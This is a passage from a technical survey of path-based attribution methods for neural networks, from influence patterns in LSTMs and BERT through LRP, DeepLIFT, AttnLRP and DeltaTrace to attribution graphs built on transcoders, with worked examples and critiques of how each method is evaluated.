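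This mechanism hardly shows up in the scores from the subject. The forget gate is a factor in the primary path's contribution, but the method attributes the whole product to the number of "boys". A separate path through the gate would contribute only as far as the subject's number changes the gate, and unit 1150 follows the structure of the sentence, which is the same for "boy" and "boys". The path scores can therefore identify the path that carries number but miss the part of the network that responds to syntax, even though that part is stronger evidence for a rule.

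*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) came to a similar conclusion about LSTMs by scoring inputs. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network using rules other than the derivative, and argues that these models do match verbs with their subjects. It is less clear how far a single mechanism extends. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured how much of the effect passes through individual neurons in several language models, and found two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence. Lu and colleagues tested only short sentences. They expect the primary path's share to shrink as the distance to the verb grows, until the network relies mostly on heuristics.

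### Skip connections in BERT

*Abstracting Influence Paths for Explaining (Contextualization of) BERT Models*, the first of several versions of the BERT study, appeared in November 2020. Lu and colleagues presented a revised version at the NeurIPS conference in 2021.

The BERT study covers more tasks than the LSTM study. In some, the model fills in a blanked-out verb in sentences of several structures. In others, it fills in a reflexive pronoun, such as "himself" or "herself", that has to match its noun in number or gender. In a sentiment task, it decides whether a short film review is positive or negative. Lu and colleagues found the patterns for all these tasks with their greedy search.

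In the finer graph, each step from one layer to the next goes through either an attention head or the skip connection around the attention block. Lu and colleagues found that 75.4% of these nodes in the patterns were skip connections. A skip connection stays at the same word, so a path from one word to another has to use attention at least once. In a six-layer model, such a path can have at most five skip connections, or 83%. At 75.4%, it would have about four and a half, so the influence of a word typically stays in place for most of the layers and moves to the blank in one or two steps.

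This is a problem for explanations that rely only on attention weights, since these leave out most of the route. But a skip connection only copies its input, so a strong path through it doesn't mean the network does important work there. The finer graph also has no separate node for the MLP, so a step counted as a skip connection goes around attention, but part of its influence may still come from the MLP that follows.

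Later studies confirm the main features of this route by other methods. The strongest paths that Du and colleagues found for subjects fit this route, as they note, even though they used natural sentences instead of Lu and colleagues' templates. But Du and colleagues' method is also based on derivatives, so it could share the same weaknesses.

Interventions provide more independent support. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, intervened on the direction in BERT's vectors that encodes the subject's number. BERT chose the right verb form 91% of the time before the intervention and the wrong one up to 85% of the time after it. The encoding moved from the subject's position in the embedding layer to the verb's position in the final layer. If the sentence contained other clues to the subject's number, such as a second verb that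 agreed with it, the encoding also spread in the middle layers to other positions that a single strongest path would leave out.

The encoding of grammatical number also changes on the way from the noun to the verb. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) reports that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb's encoding at the noun's position doesn't make the model worse at choosing the verb. A path score measures how much influence passes from one position to the other, but not how the model transforms the information along the way.

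### How much the patterns cover

Lu and colleagues define the concentration of a word's pattern as the share of the word's influence that the pattern carries. In the coarse graph, concentration was near 0.3 on the grammatical tasks and below 0.1 on sentiment. A concentration of 0.3 is high for a graph in which 100,000 paths lead from each word of a ten-word sentence to the blank, though other paths still carry more than two thirds of the influence. The low figure for sentiment is plausible, because the opinion in a review can depend on combinations of words that interact in many places, whereas agreement depends mainly on one noun.

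Lu and colleagues also report that BERT performs better on tasks where its patterns are more consistent from sentence to sentence. Consistency is different from the entropy that Du and colleagues measured, because a network could spread its influence over many paths but use the same paths for every sentence.

### The ablation test in BERT

To test whether the patterns matter for the model's answers, Lu and colleagues kept only the nodes in the patterns, set the others to zero, and measured how often the remaining network still gave the right answer. For comparison, they repeated the test with nodes that had high attention weights, nodes that had high conductance (the summed contributions of all paths through a node), and random nodes.

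The patterns did best, with a large lead over attention-based methods but a small one over conductance, a layer-based method. However, Lu and colleagues write in their abstract that the patterns account for far more of the model's performance than earlier methods of either kind.

On some tasks, the ablated network did better than the intact one. On gender agreement, its accuracy was .99, compared with .73 for the whole model. The way Lu and colleagues selected the patterns is a simpler explanation than the search having found the network's essential parts. They kept the patterns that pushed towards the correct answer, and the quantity of interest was the correct word's score minus the incorrect word's, so the selection already used the answer.

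Suppose one pattern contributes 2 to this difference and another contributes −3. Together they give −1, and the model answers wrongly. If we keep only the positive pattern, the difference is 2 and the answer is right. This improvement would happen whether or not the model had any real mechanism for gender agreement. The figures for the intact model fit this explanation. Its .73 is an average over four kinds of sentences, with accuracies of .78, .32, 1 and .8. The model was wrong about two thirds of the time on the second kind, so an ablated network that is almost always right cannot faithfully represent how the model handles those sentences.

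The selection also makes the comparison with attention and random nodes uneven, because neither attention weights nor random choice depends on which answer is correct. Conductance, like the patterns, uses the derivatives of the quantity of interest, so it can also favour nodes that support the right answer. The comparison with conductance is therefore the fairest of the three, and it has the smallest gap.

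A small gap is unsurprising because a node on a strong pattern often has high conductance, since the pattern's contribution is part of the node's sum. The two measures can differ when large positive and negative paths cancel at a node, or when the best nodes in successive layers do not lie on the same strong path. The test gives only modest evidence that these cases are common in BERT, or that the order of the nodes adds much to knowing which ones have high scores.

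A better test would select patterns by strength, whichever answer they support, and count how often the ablated model gives the same answer as the intact one, including when the intact model is wrong. The LSTM test is closer to this. Lu and colleagues used the correct answer to find the primary path, but they kept the same two nodes for every sentence, so they could not remove the opposing evidence case by case.

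Replacing values with zero causes further problems. Lu and colleagues avoided it in the LSTM study because zero closes a gate. In BERT, setting an attention head's output to zero has a clear meaning, which is that the head adds nothing. But when most of the nodes are zero, the vectors are unlike anything the model processed in training. Layer normalization then rescales what remains to the usual size. As a result, a pattern that normally supplies a small part of a vector may supply nearly all of it, which can make the pattern look more decisive than it is in the intact model.

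### A dispute over neurons in vision transformers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, criticize influence patterns for ignoring the joint effect of neurons in different layers. They propose a score for a set of neurons, one from each layer, and choose the neurons layer by layer to maximize it. They compare this method with a version of influence patterns adapted to four image classifiers, setting the neurons each method selects to zero and measuring the change in accuracy.

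| Model | Influence patterns | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | −0.50% | −2.40% |
| ViT-B-32 | −1.24% | −3.81% |
| ViT-L-32 | −1.41% | −5.28% |
| MAE-B-16 | −15.67% | −26.50% |

Removing the neurons chosen by the joint score did more damage in all four models than removing those from the influence patterns. Removing the influence-pattern neurons still did more damage than removing the most active neurons in each layer. Removing the most active neurons changed accuracy by at most 0.16% in the first three models and lowered it by 2.80% in the last.

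However, the removal test is much closer to the joint score than to influence patterns. Wang and colleagues compute the joint score by keeping the image fixed and raising the selected neurons from zero to their actual values, which is the reverse of the removal test. Influence patterns instead measure how a change in the image reaches the output through these neurons. A neuron can be important to the classifier and still transmit little of that change.

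The joint score also gives up conservation. For selected neurons with values $w_1, \dots, w_N$ and a class probability $F$, it is

$$\int_0^1 \Big(\sum_{n} w_n\Big)\Big(\sum_{l} \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_l}\Big)\,d\alpha.$$

This formula multiplies every value by every derivative, whereas completeness would require multiplying each value only by its own derivative. Two neurons with values 1 and −1 would always have a joint score of zero, no matter how much the output depended on them. For ViT-L-32, the average score was 1.0086, even though a probability cannot change by more than 1. The score was useful for finding neurons that the classifiers depend on, but it does not measure a share of the output.

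## Other local rules that preserve a total

The chain rule assigns a derivative to every edge, but other numbers can be used instead. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues showed that two popular attribution methods use the same sum over paths as the chain rule and replace the derivative only at the nonlinear functions.

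They consider networks in which each layer computes weighted sums, $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$, and then applies a nonlinear function, $x_j = f(z_j)$. The ordinary derivative multiplies the weights $w$ and the slopes $f'(z)$ along each path. Ancona and colleagues replace $f'$ with some other function $g$:

$$\frac{\partial^g x_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p \,:\, i \to \cdots \to c}\;\prod w_p \,\prod g(z)_p.$$

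Each choice of $g$ gives a different method. In the table, $z'$ is the value of $z$ when the network runs on the baseline.

| $g(z)$ | Multiplied by | Method |
|---|---|---|
| $f'(z)$ | the input | derivative times input |
| $f(z)/z$ | the input | ε-LRP |
| $\big(f(z) - f(z')\big)/(z - z')$ | the change in the input | DeepLIFT |

For any $g$, the path scores add up to the score that one backward pass with the same $g$ gives the input. Conservation therefore doesn't restrict $g$. Even $g = 0$ satisfies it, since every path then scores zero. The choice of $g$ matters for completeness, which requires the inputs' scores to add up to the change in the output.

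### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It starts with the value of the output, which it calls relevance, and hands it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. The basic version is the ε-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

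The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron receives 6 from one input, −1 from another and 1 from its bias, so that $z = 6$, and its relevance is also 6. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, the inputs get 6 and −1 and the bias gets 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, they get 5.54, −0.92 and 0.92, and the remaining 0.46 is lost.

In the LRP literature, "conservation" is the requirement that relevance have the same total in every layer. This is a stronger form of completeness, and it holds only if we count what the biases and $\varepsilon$ absorb. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) regard the relevance of a bias as preserved, because Bach and colleagues treat the bias as an extra neuron with the value one. To make the relevance of the inputs alone add up to the output, an analyst can instead divide the bias's share equally among the inputs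 or leave the bias out of the rule.

To see why this is a sum over paths, follow one path from an input $i$ through a neuron $j$ to the output $c$. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, its relevance is the output times the two shares along the way, which we can regroup:

$$\frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j}\cdot\frac{w_{cj}x_j}{z_c}\cdot x_c \;=\; x_i \cdot w_{ji}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\cdot w_{cj}\,\frac{f(z_c)}{z_c}.$$

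This is the input times the weights and a factor of $f(z)/z$ for each nonlinearity. For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, just like the derivative. In a ReLU network, ε-LRP therefore equals the derivative times the input, and it too gives no relevance to an input whose effect has saturated. In the earlier example, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the ReLU outputs 0, so LRP gives the correct total but assigns all of it to the constant 1 and none to $x$, the only input.

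Other nonlinearities cause a different problem. A sigmoid equals ½ at zero, so $f(z)/z$ grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. At $z = 0.01$ this ratio is about 50, while the derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoids.

Large numbers also appear when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 101 and −100 and has a relevance of 1, the ε-rule gives its inputs 101 and −100. LRP has several other rules for such cases. The γ-rule, in the form given by *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026), replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma\max(0, w)$, which strengthens the positive weights. The αβ-rule gives a total of $\alpha$ times the relevance to the positive contributions and $-\beta$ times the relevance to the negative ones, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. For positive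 inputs and no bias, the results are:

| Rule | Input contributing 101 | Input contributing −100 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, negligible ε | 101 | −100 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 4.8 | −3.8 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1, so the total cannot tell us which row to believe.

LRP normally adds up the shares that arrive at a node, as backpropagation adds up derivatives. GNN-LRP, a method for networks whose data are graphs, keeps them separate. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, the 2020 paper that introduced it, scores walks, which are sequences of connected nodes with one node per layer. To score a walk, the method divides the output among the nodes of the last layer, keeps only the share of the walk's node, divides that share among the nodes of the layer before, and continues down to the input. The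 search by Xiong and colleagues ranks these scores. They point out that the search works for any feed-forward network, not only for networks on graphs.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT explains a difference between two runs, one on the actual input and one on a baseline. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) introduced it with the requirement that the contributions to a neuron add up to the neuron's change from its baseline value. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) restated it with multipliers. The multiplier from $x$ to $t$ is the contribution of $x$ to the change in $t$, divided by the change in $x$:

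$$m(x, t) = \frac{C(x, t)}{\Delta x}, \qquad m(x, t) = \sum_{h} m(x, h)\; m(h, t).$$

The sum runs over the neurons $h$ of a layer between $x$ and $t$. It has the same form as the chain rule, so multipliers also multiply along paths and add across them. For a function of one variable, the multiplier is the secant slope, the slope of the straight line between its two observed values. In the saturation example with baseline 0, the input of the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, which gives a slope of ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the multiplier from $x$ to the output is also ½. Multiplying it by the change of 2 in $x$ gives 1, the full change in the output.

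Secant slopes also avoid the error that comes from averaging each derivative separately. For $u = x^2$ and $y = u^2$, with $x$ going from 0 to 1, the average derivatives along the integration line were 1 and ⅔, and their product was too small. The secant slopes are both 1, and so is their product. They chain exactly because $\Delta u$ cancels:

$$\frac{\Delta u}{\Delta x}\cdot\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta u} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}.$$

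DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs one for each step along the line from the baseline to the input. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods usually gave very similar scores, especially for simple models. The exception was an LSTM, whose gates multiply one changing quantity by another.

### Products

A product has no single secant slope, because both factors change. If they change from $u_0$ and $v_0$ to $u_1$ and $v_1$, then

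$$\Delta(uv) = v_0\,\Delta u + u_0\,\Delta v + \Delta u\,\Delta v.$$

The last term, the interaction, is nonzero only when both factors change, so a rule has to specify how to divide it between them. Derivatives at the actual input give $v_1\Delta u + u_1\Delta v$, which counts the interaction twice.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the failure with $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, both factors are 2 and the output is 4. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT in their formulation gives each input 4, for a total of 8 instead of 4. Dividing the interaction equally gives each input 2, which preserves the total. Integrated Gradients also preserves it, but gives 2⅔ to $x_1$ and 1⅓ to $x_2$ because the first factor stays at zero for the first third of the line from the baseline to the input.

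In AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues split a product's relevance equally among its factors. They derive this split from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. A product stays at zero until its last factor is added, and each of $N$ factors comes last equally often, so each gets $1/N$ of the relevance.

This argument depends on treating the product as one operation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the equal split to $x_1x_2x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rule splits the output, 24, into 12 for $x_1x_2$ and 12 for $x_3$, then gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ 6 each. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the rule gives 12 to $x_1$ and 6 to each of the others. A single operation with three factors would give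 8 to each.

You et al. also found this effect in a small softmax-free attention model trained to recognize digits. They evaluated the same matrix product in two orders. The outputs were identical, but the AttnLRP scores from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both.

### Normalization and attention

In a transformer, derivative times input loses nearly the whole total at each normalization, and the attention weights add a further error. Ali and colleagues fix both problems by holding the divisor of each normalization and all the attention weights constant at their observed values. They then apply the ordinary LRP rule to the linear operations that remain. To implement this, a programmer only has to stop derivatives from flowing through these values and compute derivative times input as before.

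In their tests, the resulting scores added up to roughly the output, with small gaps that they attributed to biases. To test the ranking of words, they started with a sentence of blanks, restored the words in order of relevance and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On a set of film reviews, derivative times input scored 0.847. Fixing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855. Fixing only the normalization raised it to 0.907, which was nearly all of the improvement from fixing both (0.908).

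The MLP's nonlinearity also needs a rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early LRP implementations for transformers left this rule out. The usual LRP rule passes a neuron's relevance through a one-variable function unchanged, since the function has only one input to receive it.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, had tried a different repair. Their propagation rule gives the full relevance of a product to each of its two factors, which doubles the total. The rule preserves the total at a skip connection, but the scores there can become very large. For example, if a block's input is 1,000 and its output is −999, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999.

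For both problems, Chefer and colleagues rescale the scores of the two parts so that their totals are proportional to their absolute sizes and add up to the relevance received. In the skip-connection example, each part now gets about 0.5. These scores are manageable and have the right total, but the part that lowered the sum has a positive score. Their final map does not preserve the total. To compute it, they multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its derivative, average over the heads, drop the negative values, add the identity matrix for the skip connection and multiply the resulting matrices across the layers. The product is again a sum over routes from word to word, but it includes only supporting evidence.

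AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights instead of fixing them. The attention output is a sum of products of weights and values, so the equal split gives half of the relevance to the weights and half to the values. The weights' half then has to pass through the softmax, for which Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big),$$

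where $x_i$ is the raw score and $s_i$ the resulting weight. For raw scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the larger weight has a relevance of 1 and the other has none, the raw scores get 0.24 and 0. A hidden bias term absorbs the other 0.76. Achtibat and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from them. As a result, the inputs' scores in AttnLRP need not add up to the output unless we count what these terms absorb.

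Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP did better than the older method of Ali and colleagues, though by very different amounts. They removed words in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. For next-word prediction with LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and the older method 7.85. On a question-answering task with Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP's top-scoring word was in the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for the older method, but with Flan-T5-XL the figures were 94% and 91%. For a vision transformer, the scores were 6.19 and 2.53. When the older method also used the γ-rule in its linear layers, as AttnLRP does, its score rose to 6.06, so AttnLRP's new treatment of attention accounts for little of that gap.

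A different test by You and colleagues gave the opposite ranking. They compared each word's score with the change in BERT's output after removing only that word. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for the method of Ali and colleagues and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25, respectively. These results do not show that either treatment of attention is better in general.

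All these methods need a suitable rule for every operation in the model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to the graph that the programming framework already builds to compute derivatives. A node normally passes on its relevance after receiving all the shares from the nodes that use its output, in the same order as ordinary backpropagation.

### DeltaTrace

*DeltaTrace*, published in October 2026, extends secant slopes to the operations of current language models. It estimates how much the words of a prompt contributed to the score $F$ of a response the model has already written, where $F$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The reference run replaces the words under study with the end-of-text marker and keeps the rest of the prompt and the response the same. The method divides $\Delta F$, the difference in score between the original and reference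 runs.

For every operation, it finds slopes that reproduce the observed change exactly. Linear maps keep their weights, and functions of one variable have secant slopes. For products, it divides the interaction equally, which is the same as using the average of each factor over the two runs. With attention weights $P$ and values $V$,

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}.$$

The softmax needs more work because each weight depends on all the raw scores. The logarithm of a weight is its raw score $z_i$ minus a normalizing term $a$ that is the same for every word. If $\ell_i = \Delta p_i/\Delta \log p_i$, then $\Delta p_i = \ell_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta a)$. The weights always sum to one, so their changes sum to zero, and solving for $\Delta a$ gives

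$$\Delta p_i = \ell_i\left(\Delta z_i - \frac{\sum_j \ell_j\,\Delta z_j}{\sum_j \ell_j}\right).$$

For example, suppose two words start with equal weights and the raw score of one rises by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. That word's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Multiplying the change in score by the derivative at the start gives a rise of 0.27, and using the derivative at the end gives 0.21, while the formula gives exactly 0.25.

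Normalization shows how much this differs from holding the divisor fixed. Root-mean-square normalization divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so it leaves $(1, 1)$ unchanged and turns $(7, 1)$ into $(1.4, 0.2)$. When the input changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(7, 1)$, the second output falls by 0.8 although the second input stays the same. DeltaTrace attributes the whole fall to the first input, which changed the divisor. If the divisor were fixed at 5, the second output would be one fifth of the second input and would not depend on the first.

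The proof that the scores add up to $\Delta F$ takes only a few lines. Let $m_v$ be the slope from a node $v$ to the final score, so that the node's contribution is $m_v \cdot \Delta v$. If the node's inputs are $u_1, \dots, u_k$, the local rule guarantees that $\Delta v = \sum_j D_j\,\Delta u_j$ for some matrices $D_j$. Therefore

$$m_v \cdot \Delta v = \sum_j \big(D_j^\top m_v\big)\cdot \Delta u_j.$$

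The right-hand side splits the contribution of $v$ among its inputs without changing the total. When several nodes use the same input, the slopes they pass back to it are added. The backward pass begins with a slope of 1 at $F$, where the contribution is $\Delta F$, and repeats this split at each node until only the network's inputs are left. Inputs that are the same in both runs have a change of zero and receive no contribution.

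The proof holds for any local rule that reproduces the change, not only the equal split. For example, giving the whole interaction to the attention weights would also conserve the total. The equal split depends on how the model groups its operations. If all three factors of $x_1x_2x_3$ rise from zero to 2, 3 and 4, DeltaTrace, like LRP, assigns them 6, 6 and 12 if the model multiplies $x_1x_2$ first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies $x_2x_3$ first.

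The same approach applies to Gated DeltaNet, a form of attention that stores information in a recurrent memory. Several quantities change together in this layer, so the method first breaks down the changes using original values for some factors and reference values for others. It then swaps the roles of the original and reference runs and averages the two sets of slopes over the whole layer. Both sets reproduce the observed change, and so does their average.

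*DeltaTrace* tests its method on two models with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks, including finding facts hidden in a long text, tracking variables through chains of assignments, mathematics, and questions that combine several facts. The deletion test masks the words a method scores highest in 20 steps and measures the area under the curve of the response's score. A lower area is better. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest area of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. On Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes standard attention with Gated DeltaNet, it beat FlashTrace, a method that traces importance recursively through a response, on 9 of 13. The table shows the tasks on which it lost to FlashTrace, with mathematics for contrast.

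| Task | Qwen3-8B: DeltaTrace | Qwen3-8B: FlashTrace | Qwen3.5-9B: DeltaTrace | Qwen3.5-9B: FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | .072 | .068 | .100 | .098 |
| Look up 4 keys | .145 | .113 | .158 | .141 |
| Look up 8 keys | .429 | .352 | .403 | .370 |
| Track a variable through 10 steps | .140 | .143 | .156 | .154 |
| Mathematics | .232 | .349 | .264 | .378 |

With eight keys on Qwen3-8B, AttnLRP also did better than DeltaTrace, with .377. But DeltaTrace found more of the relevant sentences on all the tasks with keys. With two keys, the 10% of words it scored highest included 67% of the annotated evidence, against 46% for FlashTrace. The two results are compatible because the sum rule only covers masking all the words at once, while most of the deletion test measures the effect of masking some of them.

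On 48 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts, DeltaTrace recovered all the supporting facts for 41 (85.4%) on Qwen3-8B and AttnLRP for 42 (87.5%). The deletion test masks words with the same marker that DeltaTrace uses for its reference run, which may give DeltaTrace an advantage over methods without a reference run.

The cost is two forward runs and one backward pass. On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and FlashTrace 12.2.

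### Backward rules as games

The αβ-rule does not fit the formula of Ancona and colleagues, because it treats positive and negative contributions differently instead of just changing the slope of the nonlinearity. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes both this rule and the derivative as games between two players. A marker starts at the output and moves backwards through the network, so each play traces a path.

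In the game for derivatives in a ReLU network, the player whose turn it is decides at each neuron whether to stop or continue, and the best strategy is to continue exactly when the neuron is active. If play continues, the marker moves to one of the neuron's inputs at random, with probability proportional to the absolute value of the weight. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent, and every move multiplies the value of the play by the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of 2 and −3, the marker reaches the first input with probability ⅖ and the second with probability ⅗, and the multiplier is 5. The expected values are therefore 2 for the player and 3 for the opponent. Counting the opponent's plays as negative gives the correct derivatives, 2 and −3.

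For LRP, the players choose the route themselves. The payoff for a route is the logarithm of its contribution, and the players also get a bonus for choosing unpredictably, scaled by a temperature. At a temperature of 1, the best strategy is to choose each route with probability proportional to its contribution, which is the share that LRP assigns. Biases and the constant $\varepsilon$ become exits where a play ends early, so the relevance they absorb belongs to paths that never reach an input.

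This makes the distribution over paths the main result and the input scores a summary of it. The paper measures the distance between two distributions with one backward pass. It finds that replacing trained weights with random ones can greatly change the distribution over paths even when the map of input scores still looks similar.

The games also lead to new rules, such as lowering the temperature to concentrate on the strongest routes. On a vision transformer, the exact αβ-rule scored 0.509 for placing its attribution on the object. A version with a temperature of 0.4 and a penalty for unreliable attention scores reached 0.711, compared with 0.644 for the best existing methods. But when the experimenters removed pixels in order of importance, AttnLRP did better, with 6.43 against 7.48 (lower is better). A sharper outline of the object is therefore not evidence that a method explains the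 classifier more accurately. The exact results cover only ReLU networks and attention with fixed weights.

### The running example under different rules

In the running example, $a = 2x$, $b = x + 1$ and $y = ab + x$, so $y = 14$ at $x = 2$. The table applies the main rules to this example. Rules that need a baseline use $x = 0$. The column for the constant shows the amount each rule assigns to the 1 in $b$.

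| Local rule | Through $a$ | Through $b$ | Direct | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative times input | 12 | 8 | 2 | – | 22 |
| Derivative averaged along the line | 8 | 4 | 2 | – | 14 |
| Finite changes, equal split | 8 | 4 | 2 | – | 14 |
| LRP, equal split | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| LRP, $b$ fixed | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| LRP, $a$ fixed | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

All the rules agree on the direct path, because there is only one way to split a sum among its terms. They differ only in how they split the product $ab$, which is 12. Fixing one factor gives all the credit to the other, so the result depends heavily on which factor the analyst treats as the gate. The constant gets a share under LRP, which explains the output's value, but not under the finite-change rule, which explains a change in the output, because a constant cannot contribute to a change.

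The averaged derivative and the finite-change rule agree here because both factors rise linearly with $x$. The two rules disagree in the longer network, where $y$ feeds into a second copy of the same operations. The path $x \to a \to y \to c \to z$ contributes 125⅓ with averaged derivatives and 128 with finite changes, but the total over all nine paths is 434 under both.

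## Path sums in transformers with fixed gates

With $b$ fixed at its observed value of 3, the running example becomes $y = 3a + x = 7x$. This network is linear, so the influence of each of its two remaining paths doesn't depend on the input, and the paths' contributions add up to the output with no need to integrate along a line.

Much of the recent work on path attribution in language models relies on fixing the model's gates. The analyst runs the model once on a text, records the attention weights, activation gates and normalization scales, and treats them as constants, so the remaining computation consists only of additions and multiplications by constant matrices.

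In a transformer with fixed gates, the derivative between two points in the residual stream is a sum over paths. At each attention layer, a path either takes the skip connection (the identity matrix) or goes through a head, which can carry it to another word. A step through head $h$ from word $i$ to word $j$ has the matrix $\alpha^h_{ij}W^h$, where $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the recorded attention weight and $W^h$ combines the head's value and output matrices. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) multiply these matrices along each path and add the products, which gives the exact derivative of the fixed network.

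The fixed network matches the model only on the text that supplied the constants. At $x = 3$, the true output of the running example is 27, but $7x$ is 21. The missing 6 comes from the rise in $b$, which the fixed version omits. So in a language model, the path sum doesn't explain why the gates took their values. Similarly, the path scores for the LSTM identified the path that carried grammatical number, but not what kept its gates open.

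### Features and leaves

Fixed activation gates make an MLP linear too, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so paths through them are hard to interpret. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced each MLP in GPT-2 Small with a transcoder, a wider network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input while keeping nearly all of its units at zero. Researchers call these units features, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as being inside a pair of brackets. For the word embeddings and attention outputs, Ge and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a vector from a few features.

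With fixed attention, each feature is the ReLU of a weighted sum of earlier nodes. Ge and colleagues prove that the value $a_t$ of any node $t$ then satisfies

$$a_t = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{leaves}} a_v\,\frac{da_t}{da_v},$$

where a leaf is a node with no inputs. The proof is short. A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so an active feature equals the weighted sum of its inputs, and an inactive one contributes nothing. We can replace each input by the weighted sum of its own inputs, and repeat this until only leaves remain.

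This is the completeness property for a network with fixed gates. The leaves include the word embeddings, the position embeddings, and error terms for whatever the transcoders and autoencoders did not reproduce. The formula has no bias terms, so the sum is exact only if the biases are also counted as leaves.

The terms can have either sign. Ge and colleagues studied a feature that is active inside square brackets, using the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". At the "2", an earlier feature for opening brackets contributed 102.6% of the studied feature's value. At the "3", after the inner bracket closes, the opening-bracket feature contributed 314.2%, and a feature for closing brackets supplied most of the offsetting negative contribution.

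The theorem also gives a quick way to measure a pruned graph by adding up the remaining leaves. Ge and colleagues remove a node during the backward pass as soon as its score falls below a threshold, so no score further back depends on a removed node. On 20 sentences, this recovered more of the output than removing nodes after the pass. However, their threshold is positive, so the rule removes every node with a negative score. In the bracket example, it would keep the opening brackets and drop the closing ones. The remaining leaves can then add up to more than the output, so a high recovery doesn't mean the pruned graph is complete.

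### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues applied the same approach to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their main change is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the paths, because one feature can replace a chain of similar features passing a signal from layer to layer. With one transcoder per layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these Copenhagen features to ones in the first layer.

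The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token. Its reconstruction error is about 11.5%. If it replaces the MLPs without corrections, the model's most likely next token stays the same on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the reconstruction errors back as constants and fix the attention weights and normalization scales. The result, which they call the local replacement model, has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

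An attribution graph shows this model's computation. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from a node $s$ to a node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the value of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the paths from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and skip connections that don't pass through another feature. A feature's value before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. One edge in the graph can therefore stand for a very large number of paths in the transformer.

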